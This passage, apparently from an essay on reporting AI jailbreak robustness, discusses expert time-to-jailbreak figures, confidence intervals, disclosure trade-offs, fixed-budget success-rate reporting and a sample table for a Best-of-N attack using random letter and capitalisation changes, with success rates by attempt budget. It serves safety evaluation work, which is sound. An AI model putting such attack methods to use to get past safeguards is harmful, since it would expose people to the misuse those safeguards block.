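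The first comparison measures the effect of adapting the attack, and the second measures the effect of repeating it. The two increases can't be combined, because the 57% already comes from strong attacks. The comparisons also don't show how far repetition alone would have raised the original 11%. With results for only 1 and 25 attempts, a reader also can't tell whether the rate would level off near 80% or keep climbing.

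In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute compares how long its experts took to defeat safeguards against biological misuse in two models released six months apart. They took about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a method that works across a whole range of harmful requests, for the first model and more than seven hours for the second. These figures measure the expert time needed to reach a threshold, in this case finding a universal jailbreak. They don't include an average-case rate, so they don't show the gap between the average case and the worst case.

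A search time is also a noisy measurement. Suppose that each figure came from a single search and that the chance of success was the same in every minute. If the two models were equally hard to break, there would be only about a 2% chance of the second search taking at least 42 times as long as the first, so the improvement is probably real. But the 95% interval for the true ratio would run from just over 1 to more than 1,600. Having several independent teams search each model would narrow the interval, but it would take considerable expert time.

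### Does publication help attackers or punish careful developers?

One reason for developers to keep worst-case figures vague is that the details could help attackers. A success rate, a budget and a description of the attacker's access can be useful even without a working prompt. An attacker who sees a table with one setting at 0% and another at 78.6% knows which one to try first. This helps little against a public service, where a few dozen attempts would reveal the same thing, but it helps more when the weakness is narrow and an outsider would be unlikely to find it.

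A developer can publish the rates and withhold the prompts, or delay the details of a narrow weakness until there is a fix. Ulurmak and Kurban note that keeping test sets private reduces leakage but limits what outsiders can audit, and the same applies to withheld prompts. An independent evaluator with access to the withheld material can do some of that auditing. Delay helps less for models with public weights, since the developer can't patch downloaded copies.

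The other worry is that comparing headline success rates rewards developers for searching less. Suppose one developer makes 1,000 attempts per request and reports a success rate of 60%, while a competitor makes ten and reports 5%. Customers who compare these rates will choose the competitor.

Fixed budgets remove most of this penalty, because a long search contains the results of shorter ones. If n independent attempts at a request produced c successes, the chance that m of them, picked at random, would include at least one success is

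1 − C(n − c, m) / C(n, m)

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m attempts from n. Feng and colleagues mention this formula from work on code generation. With five successes in 1,000 attempts, it gives 4.9% for a budget of ten. Averaged over all requests, it lets the first developer report a rate at the competitor's budget as well as its own. The competitor can't do the reverse without a forecast. For an adaptive attack, where the order of attempts matters, the developer can report how many targets had fallen after the tenth attempt.

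Comparing models at equal attack budgets is still unfair to a developer who has invented a better attack, because that developer's model will look worse at every budget even if it is more robust. NIST, the UK institute or another party can fix this by running the same attacks on both models. The developer could also publish the result of its private attack separately from the result of the shared one, so that readers don't confuse the two.

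### A report for one case

Hughes and colleagues' Best-of-N test on Claude 3.5 Sonnet provides enough information to fill in most of a report like this. The confidence intervals below are based on treating the 159 requests as a random sample of similar requests.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 |
| Targets | 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, the same on both sides |
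| Grader | Automatic grader, with a human check of every flagged answer |
| Threat model | Attacker sends text prompts and reads the answers |
| Attack | Random changes to letters and capitals; not adaptive |
| Budget | Up to 10,000 attempts per request, ending at the first success |
| One plain request | 0.6% (95% interval 0.02% to 3.5%) |
| Attack, 100 attempts | 41% (34% to 49%) |
| Attack, 10,000 attempts | 78% (71% to 84%) |
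| Attempts to 50% success | About 220, interpolated |
| Unmodified model | No version without safety training is publicly available |

The table leaves out the ratio because 0.6% of 159 is a single request. The 77-point difference at 10,000 attempts combines the effects of two changes, altering the text and trying again. Repeating the plain request 10,000 times would separate those effects. The 78% is also for an attacker who learns nothing from refusals, so testing the model against one who does would require another row for an adaptive attack.
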